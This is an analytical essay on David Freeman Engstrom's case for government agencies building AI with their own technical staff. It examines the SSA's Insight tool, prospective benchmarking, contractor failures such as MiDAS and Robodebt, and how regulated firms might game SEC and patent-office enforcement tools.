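# David Freeman Engstrom's case that government agencies should build AI with their own technical staff

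## What did Engstrom argue, and how did the argument change?

David Freeman Engstrom is a law professor at Stanford University who studies how government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI), for instance to choose which companies to investigate or to catch mistakes in draft rulings on disability benefits. An agency can have its own employees write this software, or it can pay a company for it through procurement, the legal process government uses to buy goods and services. Engstrom has argued, mostly with co-authors, that agencies should not buy by default and that they need their own technologists.

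Engstrom, Ho and colleagues (2020) make the fullest version of the argument in *Government by Algorithm*, a study of how US federal agencies use machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns patterns from data. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure and recommends improvements, commissioned the study, but the opinions in it are the writers' own. The four lead authors were Engstrom, his Stanford colleague Daniel Ho, Catherine Sharkey of New York University, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the Supreme Court of California. According to Stanford Law School, Engstrom and Ho jointly led the research team, which included law students and computer scientists. The team reviewed 142 agencies and found 157 uses of AI, some in operation and many still being planned or tested.

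Engstrom shares credit for the argument because he wrote all three chapters with other people. Nitisha Baronia, Engstrom, Ho, Shawn Musgrave and Sharkey wrote the chapter on building internal capacity. Engstrom, Ho and Liza Starr wrote the one on gaming, which means changing one's behaviour or paperwork to get a better result from a tool without changing what the agency wants to measure. Engstrom and Reed Sawyers wrote the chapter that weighs contractors against in-house staff.

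### Make or buy

The chapter on capacity starts from what economists call the make-or-buy decision. In theory, a private firm has more expertise and can do the work for less, but an agency benefits only if it can tell good work from bad. It can do that when quality is easy to measure and the job leaves little to judgement. When quality is hard to monitor and the job calls for discretion, a contractor can cut corners and the agency may never notice. Baronia, Engstrom and their co-writers put it this way: "Contracting out makes more sense for police cars than for police officers." A city can check a car against its specification, but it can't write a contract that covers what an officer should do on every call.

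AI tools have parts of both kinds. Upgrading an agency's computers or merging its databases is technically hard but fairly standard, and Engstrom and colleagues are content for agencies to buy that work. They see designing and maintaining a tool that picks enforcement targets as closer to the police officer's work, because someone has to keep adjusting the tool and many of the adjustments are choices about law and policy.

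This theory is much older than its application to AI. The chapters cite Oliver Williamson's 1999 article on public and private bureaucracies for the make-or-buy frame. The article looks at transaction costs, which are roughly the costs of arranging and policing a deal rather than doing the work. The division of tasks into "commodity" and "custom" comes from John Donahue, writing in a 2009 collection on government by contract. He describes a commodity task as well defined, fairly easy to evaluate, and available from competing suppliers. An endnote to the contractors chapter names two ways of cutting corners. In "creaming", a provider favours the cases that will most improve the measure the contract rewards. In "shirking", it exploits vague terms to lower quality while keeping to the letter of the deal. Engstrom and Sawyers also suggest that contractors may care less than civil servants about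 transparency and non-discrimination, citing a law review article by Wendy Netter Epstein on the failures of public-private contracting.

The writers support their claims about AI less well than their claims about contracting in general. Twice they suggest that database and infrastructure work is standard enough to buy, but both times the endnote cites technical papers unrelated to contracts, one on recognising handwriting and the other on reading charts. This may be only an editing slip, but it means the argument from police cars to software rests on analogy.

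One empirical study turns up in three separate endnotes. Levin and Tadelis (2007), in *Contracting for Government Services*, asked why American cities keep some services in-house and hand others to private firms. (The endnotes cite the version that a journal published in 2010.) Their model is simple enough to follow in full. A city wants a service of quality q from a worker, and

q = (ρ + e)t

where t is the time the worker spends, ρ is baseline productivity and e is effort. The city can check hours at almost no cost. Writing and enforcing a standard for quality is expensive, and no contract can specify effort directly. Suppose the city pays for hours. Effort is tiring and earns the worker nothing extra, so e falls to zero and the city gets ρt. Now suppose it pays for results. The worker has a reason to try harder, because effort gets the job done in less time, but the city has to bear the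 cost of setting the standard and policing it. Levin and Tadelis show that the best contract uses one method or the other and never both. They treat payment for hours as in-house employment and payment for results as outsourcing.

In this model, the city's own employees have no special insight into the job, are no more devoted to the public than contractors, and produce less per hour. The city still uses them when a good contract would cost even more to write and police. This is a respectable reason to keep work in-house, but Engstrom and his co-authors stress a different one, that insiders make a better product.

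The data match the model's predictions about what cities choose. The economists Levin and Tadelis had survey records on 1,043 cities, for services from trash collection to policing. City employees alone delivered 60% of the services, and private contractors were involved in 20%. Levin and Tadelis also asked a set of city administrators how hard it would be to write and monitor a contract for each of thirty services. A service that was one standard deviation harder to contract for was eight percentage points less likely to be privatised, a drop of about 40%. Cities were also more likely to privatise services whose quality mattered less to residents.

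These findings concern managers' choices. The managers may well be right to prefer in-house production where quality matters, but the study doesn't measure whether it made services better. The closest it comes to measuring an outcome is spending. Cities that contracted more spent notably less per resident, though Levin and Tadelis decline to draw a causal conclusion from that. Yet Engstrom and Sawyers cite this study for their closing conclusion that in-house production will yield tools "on average, better tailored to subtle governance tasks", more compliant with law and less prone to leaks. Their endnote fairly describes the finding as a preference for in-house production where quality matters.

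### Three claims for in-house tools

The verdict combines three claims. One is that an agency's own technologists can better fit a tool to its work. An outside engineer often doesn't know the problem in detail, or the rules and office habits around it, and may be badly placed to turn law into code. Technologists who work beside the officials can go back and forth between law and code, as the lawyer-programmers at the Social Security Administration did when they built Insight, which flags possible errors in draft disability decisions. An enforcement tool that learned from old cases also needs frequent revision, because people find new ways to break the law. Engstrom and Sawyers doubt that a generic product and a slow procurement process can meet that need.

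Building in-house can also improve accountability, an agency's ability to explain and answer for what a tool does. Staff who build a system can make it open to inspection, testing and correction from the start, an approach known as accountability by design. A vendor may have commercial reasons to keep a system's workings secret.

The remaining claim is that in-house tools are harder to game, because fewer outsiders know how they work and less of that knowledge reaches people who want to evade them. The contractors chapter illustrates this with enforcement tools at four agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, and the Internal Revenue Service, which collects federal taxes. It also cites the Department of Homeland Security's facial recognition system, which someone on the no-fly list might learn to fool.

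Engstrom and colleagues make the case more firmly in the executive summary than in the chapters. In the summary, they write that technical capacity "must come from within" if agencies are to use AI responsibly. In the chapters, they write that good tools will "often" require internal capacity and that building staff capacity "may" yield tools that fit better. They also concede, in the chapter on contractors, that private firms may produce more sophisticated tools at lower cost, partly because federal salary limits keep agencies from hiring the best engineers.

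Engstrom's argument combines a recommendation that agencies write their own AI tools with a recommendation that they employ people who understand such tools well enough to choose and check them, whoever wrote the code. An agency could adopt either one separately. Engstrom and Sawyers say that an agency needs a baseline of technical ability even when it buys its tools. Christopher Walker, who reviewed the report in September 2020 for Jotwell, an online journal of short reviews of legal scholarship, took this to be a central message, writing that the authors "strongly recommend internal development even when an agency procures" its AI from outside. Evidence that agencies need technical staff is not necessarily evidence that they should write their own tools, and the figures that Engstrom and his colleagues present first mainly concern whether agencies can build AI at all.

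### What the sourcing figures can bear

Those figures come from a search the team ran between January and August 2019. The team started with a list of roughly 300 federal bodies, removed the military and intelligence services and any body with fewer than 400 employees, and searched the web for signs of machine learning at each of the remaining 142. A "use case" was any instance in which an agency had deployed such a tool for a core function or had considered doing so. Agency staff were the main developers of 84 of the 157 use cases, or 53%. Commercial contractors accounted for 33%, and non-commercial partners, such as universities and public competitions, for 14%.

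Much of the writing on government algorithms had assumed that agencies simply buy them, so a count showing that most were not bought was news. But the numbers are less certain than they look. The team relied on public documents. Only a third of the 157 uses were fully deployed, and the count includes tools at the planning stage, which by the team's own definition nobody had yet built. The shares add up to 100%, although the chart they come from has a further column for tools whose developer the team could not establish. The gaming chapter also puts the contractors' share at "roughly 30%". Ten agencies accounted for 77 of the 157 uses, with the Office of Justice Programs, the Securities and Exchange Commission and NASA at the top. Walker noticed that most of the agencies experimenting with AI had substantial resources. The Securities and Exchange Commission's ability to write its own software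 is little evidence that an agency with a fraction of its budget could do the same.

The shares also don't measure the tools' quality. Computer scientists on the team tried to grade each use for technical sophistication, from basic statistical models up to deep learning, which uses large neural networks. They could place only 12% in the top grade, and the public record was too thin to grade 61%. The text of *Government by Algorithm* doesn't compare in-house and purchased tools on these grades, or on accuracy, cost or error. Sophistication would have been a poor measure of usefulness anyway. The Patent and Trademark Office built a search tool called Sigma in-house but never fully rolled it out, because it made only examiners with a computer science background more efficient.

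In the chapter that presents the survey, Engstrom and colleagues conclude from the 53% figure that there is "substantial creative appetite within agencies". In the executive summary, they say the same figure "underscores the critical importance" of building internal capacity. The figure supports the first, more modest conclusion but not the second, because counting who builds the tools can't show who should build them.

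In September 2020 the four lead authors retold their findings for a wider audience, in a stronger tone, in *AI's Promise and Peril for the U.S. Government* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020), a policy brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. They wrote that many of the most compelling federal tools came from "innovative, public-spirited technologists – not profit-driven private contractors". They offered no measure of what made a tool compelling, and the team had picked the case studies behind the remark to illustrate a range of agencies and techniques. On the brief's last page of argument, they listed how to weigh internally built tools against contractors with AI products ready to sell as a question still to be answered. The evidence seems to support leaving that question open more than it supports their earlier claim about who built the most compelling tools.

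### From building to overseeing

Engstrom returned to the subject alone in a December 2021 keynote address at HEC Paris, a French business school. Three years later, a law review published an expanded version, *The Automated State* (Engstrom 2024). Building AI in-house is a secondary topic in the essay, which mainly answers critics who want bans, licensing schemes or full disclosure for government AI. Engstrom thinks legislatures are unlikely to pass much of this, because for every scandal there will be a case where automation made government fairer or more accurate. He expects judges to do most of the regulating, by adapting ordinary administrative law.

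Technical capacity plays a smaller and different part in this essay. Engstrom writes that the most likely outcome is gradual legal change, "perhaps" along with efforts to strengthen agencies' internal technical capacity so that they can more responsibly "adopt and oversee" new tools. He does not list building tools among the purposes of that capacity. He worries most about the slow harm done by crude systems in thousands of small government offices. His recurring example is MiDAS, the Michigan system that wrongly flagged thousands of people for unemployment fraud. It ran on simple if-then rules that anyone could have printed out and read. Offices with little technical skill and tight budgets end up with poorly designed tools, "whether homegrown or procured from contractors", and then lack the means to supervise them.

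That aside about homegrown tools is a fairly large concession. The 2020 argument was that a tool's source predicts its quality. Here the argument is that quality depends on the agency's competence, and that an agency without it will do badly whether it builds or buys its software. Engstrom still treats the Social Security Administration's team as his model of good practice, but he now contrasts it with an underpowered local system rather than a contractor's product.

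The older worry about contractors remains in Engstrom's account of how AI redistributes discretion, meaning the power to decide. Discretion shifts "up" to managers, who can watch and direct front-line staff more closely. It shifts "over" to technologists, at the expense of the lawyers, economists and policy analysts who work alongside them. It also shifts "out" to private companies through procurement. This last shift is an objection to buying AI even if the purchased tool is excellent, because it concerns who makes the decisions, not how good they are. An agency that builds its own tools stops the shift outwards but still hands power to its own programmers, and Engstrom leaves open which of the shifts will prove strongest.

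Late in the essay, Engstrom comes closer to his 2020 position. He argues that most oversight schemes provide for a single inspection, either before a system launches or after it has done damage, whereas the choices that matter come in between, as designers build, test and revise. As one remedy, he suggests that courts defer to agencies that design, supervise and evaluate their tools with care, though he grants that the Supreme Court weakened the legal basis for this in 2024, when it ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Staff who write their own code are well placed to watch those in-between choices, but Engstrom doesn't draw that conclusion, and his proposal wouldn't exclude an agency that bought a tool and then tested it properly. In his closing paragraph, he names "embedded technical capacity" among the things that can steer AI in government towards good ends, but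 doesn't say whether those staff should write software or check someone else's.

This falls short of a change of mind, since Engstrom withdraws nothing and cites the 2020 report throughout. Part of the difference comes from the subject. The earlier work covered only machine learning at large federal agencies, while the essay also covers state and local offices and tools as simple as spreadsheets, and few people would advise a struggling county benefits office to write its own AI. Still, the later position requires much less of agencies. An agency could meet it while buying every tool it uses, as long as it kept people on staff who could tell when a tool was going wrong.

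## Are tools built by agency staff more lawful and accountable?

Engstrom and his co-authors think tools built by agency staff are more lawful and accountable, because programmers have to make legal decisions as they write code. A statute seldom specifies everything a programmer needs to know. American disability rules, for example, treat older claimants differently from younger ones, so a ruling that applies the guideline for the wrong age group is probably mistaken. Software that catches this error needs the claimant's age, but a claim can cover several years. Somebody has to decide, as a question of disability law, whether to use the claimant's age when the disability began, when the claim arrived or when the judge ruled.

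Other choices are closer to policy. An enforcement tool that scores companies for risk needs a cut-off above which it labels a company "high risk". Raising the cut-off means investigators miss more offenders but trouble fewer innocent firms. Engstrom and colleagues point out that setting it requires weighing the harm to society from each kind of mistake. A program that changes who qualifies for a benefit may also amount to a new rule. Agencies normally have to publish new rules in draft for public comment, and some courts have ruled against states that skipped this step. The Social Security Administration could face a similar question about the model it uses to fast-track claims that look likely to succeed. The model appears to exclude disabilities that began early, a criterion that neither statute nor regulation explicitly mentions.

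Colorado's benefits system shows how badly translating law into code can go. Calo and Citron (2020) report in *The Automated Administrative State* that the system applied more than 900 rules that had never gone through public comment. It cut off breast cancer patients from Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, under income and asset limits that no law authorised. It also required caseworkers to ask applicants whether they were beggars. Calo and Citron attribute such errors in benefits software mostly to programmers' mistakes or inattention.

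A programmer who works beside the officials, or used to be an official, can combine the two kinds of knowledge in an afternoon. She writes a check, runs it on past rulings, finds that it flags a lawful one, then rereads the regulation and rewrites the check. A contractor's engineer can do this too, but each round may need a meeting, a new specification or a change to the contract. An engineer who doesn't know the regulation may also never notice that the check is wrong, which is probably a greater danger than delay because the agency can at least see a delay.

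### Insight

The main evidence that this works in practice is Insight, the Social Security Administration's error-checking tool. Kurt Glaze proposed it in 2015 to the Office of Appellate Operations, which handles the last stage of appeal inside the agency. Glaze was an agency attorney who had spent years deciding cases and was interested in computer science. The office could hire only attorneys, so its deputy executive director, Gerald Ray, had been looking for attorneys who also knew statistics, econometrics or computer science.

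Glaze and Ray tell this story themselves. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) calls the approach "stealth innovation". After failing to get extra staff, the office stopped asking for resources and advertising its projects. It raised the output of its existing staff from 94 cases each in fiscal year 2009 to 161 in 2017, and eventually moved about 6% of those staff to long-range analytical work. Other agencies would struggle to copy this, because it took a manager willing to work around the hiring rules and a lawyer who happened to program, and the agency still had no clear promotion path for such people.

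When an employee runs Insight on a ruling, the software extracts the ruling's findings and pulls the claimant's records from the case system. It then runs more than 30 checks, which the agency calls quality flags. Some are simple, such as whether a cited regulation exists or whether the ruling applies the right guideline for the claimant's age. Others compare the physical limits described in the ruling with the demands of a job the claimant can supposedly do, using a federal dictionary of occupations last updated in the late 1990s. If a fixed rule can't find those limits in the text, a trained model may extract them. The developers included a flag only if it was right more than 80% of the time. Insight doesn't recommend an outcome, and the employee decides whether a flag matters.

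In the years before Glaze wrote any code, members of the agency's Appeals Council had mapped disability policy as a decision tree covering about 2,000 types of case, and standard templates had made rulings easier for software to read. Much of the work of turning law into logic was therefore already done. An agency could give such a decision tree to a contractor, so this part of Insight's success is as much a reason for agencies to write down their own rules clearly as to employ programmers.

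The most detailed outside check is a 2019 audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies*. It includes results from the appeals office's own study of about 50,000 cases from the first five months in which all its analysts could use the tool. Analysts who used Insight recorded 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who didn't, and processed cases 4.7 days faster on average. Senior reviewers sent back 12.6% of users' cases for more work, compared with 21.5% of non-users' cases.

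These are large differences, but analysts could choose whether to use Insight. Engstrom and Ho (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* that the more motivated analysts may have chosen it, and they might have done better work anyway. The evidence is weaker still for the hearing offices, where writers draft rulings for judges. The auditors couldn't tell whether Insight had improved those rulings or reduced the number that came back from appeal, because the agency had tracked too little.

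The auditors also surveyed 633 employees with access to Insight. Of the 302 who replied, 274 had used it, and about four in five of those thought its flags were accurate. In the appeals office, whose staff built the tool, 37% of users said it made them faster and 7% said it made them slower. In the hearing offices, 10% said faster and 23% said slower, though these figures are rough because only 70 users there answered. One user gave a likely reason for the slowdown, which was that most of the feedback arrived after the writer had finished the draft, so acting on it meant rewriting. Glaze said, "I developed the flags that I wanted to have available as an adjudicator." The tool seems to have suited his office better than others in the same agency, so building a tool "in-house" may require its builders to be closer to its users than simply sharing an employer.

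Another of the auditors' findings bears directly on lawfulness. The Social Security Administration's policy office, which is responsible for keeping disability policy consistent, had not reviewed Insight's flags, even though the agency had already released the tool nationwide and required hearing-office writers to use it on rulings fully in the claimant's favour. Experts in the appeals office had checked the policy references attached to the flags, but that office had built the tool and was reviewing its own work. The agency agreed to have the policy office review the flags.

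Agency employees had the idea for Insight and built the prototype, and contractors then helped make it work at scale. The agency had spent more than $3.4 million on Insight by the time of the audit, much of it to turn the prototype into a system for thousands of users. Glaze and colleagues write that this investment gave the project access to contractors as well as the agency's own developers.

The Social Security Administration (2024) listed Insight in its AI inventory as software for staff at the hearings and appeals levels, and the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025) described it as still in use at both levels in April 2025. Its status in 2026 is less clear, because the agency's public AI page, *Super intelligence at Social Security*, names no individual tools and refers readers to a separate inventory. Eight years of use is some evidence of value, but an agency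 can keep using software for other reasons.

The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears disputes over veterans' benefits, got its case-management system, Caseflow, without a lawyer who could program. It relied on the U.S. Digital Service, a federal team of technologists who worked with other agencies. James Ridgway, who helped oversee the project, insisted that the technologists stay on site and watch people use the system. He thought engineers who run surveys for two weeks, leave, and return two years later with a finished product will produce "a disaster". The technologists worked for the government but not for the Board, and a contract could also meet Ridgway's objection by requiring outside engineers to work in the building. Engstrom and colleagues rely on Ridgway's account and don't measure how much staying on site improved Caseflow.

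### Accountability and trade secrets

A tool that applies the law correctly can still be hard to challenge when it makes a mistake. Calo and Citron note that people who contested automated benefit decisions often struggled because the software kept no record of how it reached those decisions. Accountability by design would include keeping such records from the start. Engstrom and colleagues expect an agency's own technologists to do this as a matter of good engineering and professional ethics, without a court order.

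Yet they also write that some agencies are more likely to do it than others. They cite the Food and Drug Administration and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which both face a high chance of court review and public scrutiny. If that is right, outside pressure explains some of what they credit to professional ethics.

Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, gives more weight to what happens inside agencies. Courts review government decisions sporadically and tend to look at individual errors, and legislatures can't foresee which safeguards a system will need. Haim cites Social Security's disability program, which repeated reforms and lawsuits failed to fix, and argues that internal efforts have often done better. This is a good argument for internal supervision, but it doesn't show that agency staff should write the software, because an agency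 can also supervise software it buys.

Trade secrecy shows the difference between building and buying more clearly. The Department of Homeland Security reported that it could not explain the failure rates of its iris-scanning technology because of the "proprietary technology being used". An agency in this position can't easily tell whether the fault lies in the camera, the software or the way staff use them, or whether the failures will affect some travellers more than others. Employees who had written the code could at least have checked it for the cause.

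An agency that builds its own tool has access to the code, but the public may still be unable to see how the tool works. Enforcement agencies have reason to hide how their tools work from the people they investigate. Privacy law protects the claimants' data behind a tool like Insight, which makes the tool hard for outsiders to evaluate. Some machine-learning models are also so complex that their own engineers can't explain a particular result.

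A contract could often give the agency the same access. Federal contracts can secure broad rights in software that a company writes for the job, but a product the company developed earlier at its own expense usually comes with a narrower licence. The company may also charge more for its code or refuse to share it. Even with the code, the agency needs somebody who can read it, a point Engstrom and Sawyers make with the example of the iris scanners.

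### Prospective benchmarking

Engstrom and Ho also proposed a way to check a tool without access to its code. Under prospective benchmarking, an agency has staff decide a random sample of cases without the tool, then compares the results with those of the AI-assisted cases. For Insight, the agency might switch the software off for one ruling in ten. Because the cases would be chosen at random, a difference in results could no longer come from keener analysts choosing to use the software.

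The sample needn't be huge. Suppose analysts handled 1,000 cases without Insight and 9,000 with it, and reviewers sent back the same shares as in the appeals office's study, 21.5% and 12.6%. If the cases were independent, the standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance typically moves it, would be about 1.3 percentage points, so a real gap of nearly nine points would be easy to detect.

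Engstrom and Ho consider benchmarking particularly useful for contractors' tools. The agency can measure how well cases turn out and hold the company to that standard, even if it doesn't know how the software works. Benchmarking also gives the agency fresh data for updating a model and keeps some employees in practice at deciding cases unaided.

The method has weaknesses, most of which Engstrom and Ho acknowledge. Analysts who are used to Insight may look only for the errors it flags, even when it is off, so the comparison would understate what the tool misses. Employees who fear for their jobs might work unusually hard on the cases without AI to make the tool look bad, while its supporters might put less effort into them to make it look good. Engstrom and Ho suggest including people who had long experience before the tool arrived and having staff review cases in teams.

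The lack of an independent standard for correct decisions is harder to overcome. Engstrom and Ho themselves cite the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who wrote that there is "no objective, external referent" for an accurate decision in this kind of work. Benchmarking could show that Insight changes how often reviewers send cases back, but showing that the resulting decisions were more correct would require some further standard.

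Engstrom and Ho doubt that agencies will do any of this voluntarily, because they have more to gain from advertising successes than from finding failures. They suggest that Congress, the president or the courts could push agencies into it. Their doubt is hard to reconcile with the hope that in-house technologists will make systems accountable of their own accord. Insight was built by the kind of staff that Engstrom recommends, yet in 2022, about five years after its release, its creator and his co-authors wrote that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy and returned cases had been "limited".

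### Failures of bought and built tools

The best-known failures of government software include tools built by agency staff and tools built by contractors. In 2016 Arkansas stopped sending nurses to assess how much home care disabled people needed and hired a company to build an algorithm instead. The algorithm reduced an amputee's care because the person had "no foot problems". Calo and Citron recount how state officials admitted in federal court that they didn't know how the system worked, while its developers and vendors couldn't or wouldn't explain it. The officials also conceded that they often lacked the expertise to detect its errors. Almost everything Engstrom fears about contracting out happened here, but the state had also failed to employ anyone who could check the tool.

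Michigan also bought its system, MiDAS, which Fast Enterprises, a private software company, built for the state's unemployment agency. The agency let the software accuse people of fraud without a human examining the case. This was a bigger problem than secret code, since the system's rules were simple. When the state reviewed the automatic fraud findings, it judged more than nine in ten of them wrong. At that error rate, an official who checked twenty files at random would have seen the problem.

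Australia's Robodebt scheme is harder to reconcile with the claim that tools built in-house are more lawful. Officials at the Department of Human Services designed it to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. But entitlement depended on what people earned in each fortnight, so someone with irregular work could appear to owe money when they didn't. The government's own lawyers warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that it would need a change in the law, but the government went ahead without one. In 2019 it conceded that debts calculated this way were unlawful.

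The Dutch tax administration used its own risk model to select childcare-benefit claims for closer checks, and the model counted not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The country's data protection authority found this discriminatory and unlawful. Engstrom wants people inside the agency to make legal and policy decisions like the choice of that indicator, but in this case the agency itself was responsible for the unlawful choice.

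None of these cases isolates the effect of who builds a tool. Arkansas and Michigan bought software and supervised it badly, while the Social Security Administration built Insight with unusually skilled lawyers. A fair test would compare agencies that wrote their tools with equally capable agencies that bought and tested them, and Engstrom and his colleagues didn't have that comparison. In these cases, tools failed where agencies lacked people who could both recognise an error and get the agency to act on it. Writing software may still be a good way to train such people, because they learn how a tool fails by trying to make it work, though testing other people's software could teach some of the same lessons.

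## Does building in-house make a tool harder to game?

Insight checks the drafts of government employees, who mostly want to get a ruling right. An enforcement tool's task is harder because some of the people it examines are trying to fool it. Engstrom and his co-authors think this is a strong reason for an agency to build its own software. Their main example is a tool the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) uses to look for fraud among investment advisers.

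Advisers who manage more than $25 million must file Form ADV every year. The form covers their business, fees, conflicts of interest and disciplinary history, much of it in free text. As Engstrom and colleagues describe it, the SEC's Form ADV Fraud Predictor turns the filings into blocks of text and finds groups of words that tend to appear together, which it treats as topics. A second model, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then rates each adviser as a high, medium or low priority. The SEC trained this model on past advisers whom staff had referred for enforcement, using the topics and information from interviews and site visits. The tool gives a rough explanation for each high rating, because a "high risk" label alone on dozens of pages of disclosures did not persuade investigators.

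In the simplest form of gaming, a dishonest adviser who knew which phrases raised the rating could leave them out and carry on with the fraud. In adversarial learning, the evader uses machine learning too, for instance by training an imitation of the SEC's model and rewriting a filing until the imitation rates it "low". Engstrom and colleagues warn that patent applicants could add random noise to their drawings, a small change that is known to make leading image models misclassify pictures. At the extreme, an attacker could get into the tool itself and corrupt it with false data.

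Some tools are harder to game because the suspect doesn't supply the data. The SEC's ATLAS looks for people trading on inside information for the first time. It learns what ordinary trading looks like from people who lost money on a stock, then picks out those who made money and traded differently. Its records come from brokers, and regulators punish brokers who get them wrong. Engstrom and Ho note that the SEC fined Citigroup $7 million in 2016 over 2,382 faulty submissions. An insider could still disguise a trade by making many others, but that costs more than rewording a paragraph of Form ADV. An agency can choose data that are hard to fake whether it builds its tool or buys it.

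### Leaks, conflicts and updates

Engstrom and colleagues argue that building a tool in-house limits leaks of its technical details, avoids contractors who also serve the regulated parties, and lets staff keep updating the tool as misconduct changes. Updating matters for tax shelters, for example, because once the authorities learn to spot one kind, the tax-avoidance industry designs another, and an old model will detect it only if it resembles the earlier kind. None of this shows that an agency can more easily tell when someone is gaming a tool its own staff built.

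The evidence on leaks is thin. Engstrom and colleagues cite enforcement tools at four agencies as a "compelling illustration", but the examples show that such tools are worth attacking, and purchased tools are equally worth attacking. One of the four, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, had spent nearly $200 million on contracts to develop its fraud detection system.

In-house tools may even be easier for outsiders to learn about. Engstrom and Ho write that agencies rarely publish full technical details, either because contractors built the system or because the agency fears gaming. They therefore focused on tools built by agency staff, which let them give "richer insights" into how the systems worked. SEC staff gave them interviews, and their article names the types of model and describes the training data, though the SEC withheld the exact features that ATLAS and ARTEMIS use.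 There is no sign that these disclosures helped anyone evade the law. But they suggest that agency technologists may be more willing than contractors to talk about their work, which helps the public understand the tools but weakens the claim about leaks.

The claim about conflicts of interest rests on a single case. The US Patent and Trademark Office sorts patent applications by subject using more than 250,000 codes, which help decide which group of examiners, called an art unit, will handle each one. Some art units approve more applications than others, so applicants have long worded their applications to reach one that approves more. The office pays a company, Serco, to do the sorting with machine learning and human experts. Serco also sold services to patent applicants and advertised its work for the office as a reason to hire it. One of the Serco web pages that Engstrom and colleagues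 cite is titled "Art Unit Analysis".

Serco had a motive and an opportunity to help its clients game the system. Engstrom and colleagues don't report that it passed on anything confidential, and a company can sell its general experience of the patent office without revealing secrets. Even so, applicants who could afford the advice were buying it from the company that sorted their applications. The office could have avoided this by doing the sorting itself or by choosing a supplier with no patent applicants as clients.

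### Who gets caught

Engstrom and his co-authors worry about who benefits from gaming as well as how much fraud it hides. In an invented example, an agency oversees 1,000 firms, 50 of which break the law. Its tool flags 100 firms and catches 40 violators, 16 of them large firms and 24 small, for a hit rate of 40%. Then someone sells a description of the tool at a price only large firms can pay. The 16 large violators rewrite their filings and escape, and 16 innocent firms are flagged instead. The agency still examines 100 firms, but its hit rate falls to 24% and every violator it catches is a small firm. It also examines 76 innocent firms instead of 60, and an investigation is a burden even to a firm that has done nothing wrong.

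Large firms may be able to game a tool without leaked information about how it works. Engstrom and colleagues expect the Form ADV tool to fall more heavily on small investment firms because these, unlike Goldman Sachs, have no "stable of computer scientists" to work out how it behaves. Building the tool in-house does little to prevent this, since firms can reverse-engineer it from the outside. Engstrom and colleagues fear that people who think the system is rigged will stop supporting any government use of such tools.

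Gaming doesn't always favour the rich. Some scholars see lax taxation of cash businesses as a kind of gaming that may usefully redistribute income. Enforcement can also fall on small firms without any gaming. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services told Congress in 2014 that judging its fraud system by the money recovered could steer the system towards local providers, who lack the offshore networks that others use to hide their gains.

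Updating the model could make the imbalance worse. Suppose the agency in the invented example retrains its model on the violators it caught after the leak. All 24 are small firms, so the new model may associate fraud with small firms and miss the methods large firms use. Engstrom and colleagues warn about this kind of feedback loop and recommend updating from random samples that include firms the tool had not flagged. In-house staff can retrain a model more often, but without such a sample they may only reinforce the error sooner.

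The agency would also struggle to tell that anyone had gamed its tool. If 16 large firms had stopped breaking the law, the hit rate would have fallen to the same 24%. To tell evasion from reform, the agency would have to examine some of the 900 firms the tool didn't flag. Ten of those were violators before the leak. There would still be ten if the large firms had reformed, but 26 if they had evaded the tool. The agency could examine a random sample of 300, three times as many examinations as the tool prompts, and expect to find about three violators if the firms had reformed and about nine if they had evaded it.

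The US tax authority has historically run random audits, which can reveal violators that a tool misses, but Engstrom and Ho write that the SEC has no comparable data. SEC technologists did test the Form ADV tool with one regional office by checking how often examiners confirmed the problems it flagged. That test measures how often the tool's flags are right, but it can't reveal the firms the tool missed. To find those, the SEC needed random examinations, which it could have used to test a purchased tool just as well.

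### Why contractors both leak and hide

In the same paragraph, Engstrom and colleagues accuse contractors of leaking a tool's details and of hiding them behind trade-secret claims. These accusations conflict less than they seem to, because a secret is worth selling only while few people know it. Any company with a valuable product has a reason to hide how it works from rivals, and perhaps from the agency too if that makes the company harder to replace. It has a reason to leak only if some of its other customers would benefit, as patent applicants might. A contractor that sells only to governments has much less reason to leak. Its secrecy is bad for accountability but may protect an enforcement tool from gaming quite well.

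Agency employees, like contractors, might sell their knowledge of a tool, according to Karanicolas (2024) in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report to ACUS. Someone who knew which patterns the SEC's software flags as insider trading could sell that information or trade on it. Federal employees must stay out of matters that affect a company where they are seeking a job, and the law restricts some of what they may do after they leave. Karanicolas doubts that these rules suit AI, because the useful knowledge can be as slight as which keywords send a patent application to a lenient examiner.

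If agencies hire more technologists, more will eventually leave. In 2019 the government made it easier for agencies to hire information technology staff directly, but only for four-year terms, which agencies can extend to a maximum of eight years. An engineer who joins the SEC this way will need another job when the term ends, and a bank may well pay more than the government.

Other employees may game a tool while they still work for the agency. Engstrom mentions social workers who got around the risk-scoring systems their managers had introduced, to help their clients or because they resented becoming data-entry clerks. They learned how the software behaved by using it every day, so keeping its code inside the agency would not have stopped them.

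### Secrecy and the public

Keeping an enforcement tool secret from evaders usually means keeping it secret from the public as well, which weakens the claim that in-house tools are more accountable. Courts are unlikely to provide that accountability instead. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, and later cases extended similar protection to most enforcement decisions. Engstrom concludes that almost any challenge to an agency's use of an algorithm to choose its targets would fail. A small investment firm that suspected the SEC's tool of singling out firms like it could not inspect the tool or get a judge to do so.

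The usual technical defences against gaming are to make a model more complex, change it periodically or add some randomness, but Engstrom and colleagues accept that these make it harder for people to understand. Explaining the model's results, on the other hand, can make it easier to game. A note on why the tool flagged a filing helps an SEC investigator check the tool's reasoning, but would also show a dishonest adviser what to rewrite. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that agencies must sometimes tolerate gaming for the sake of openness, and sometimes do without an algorithm.

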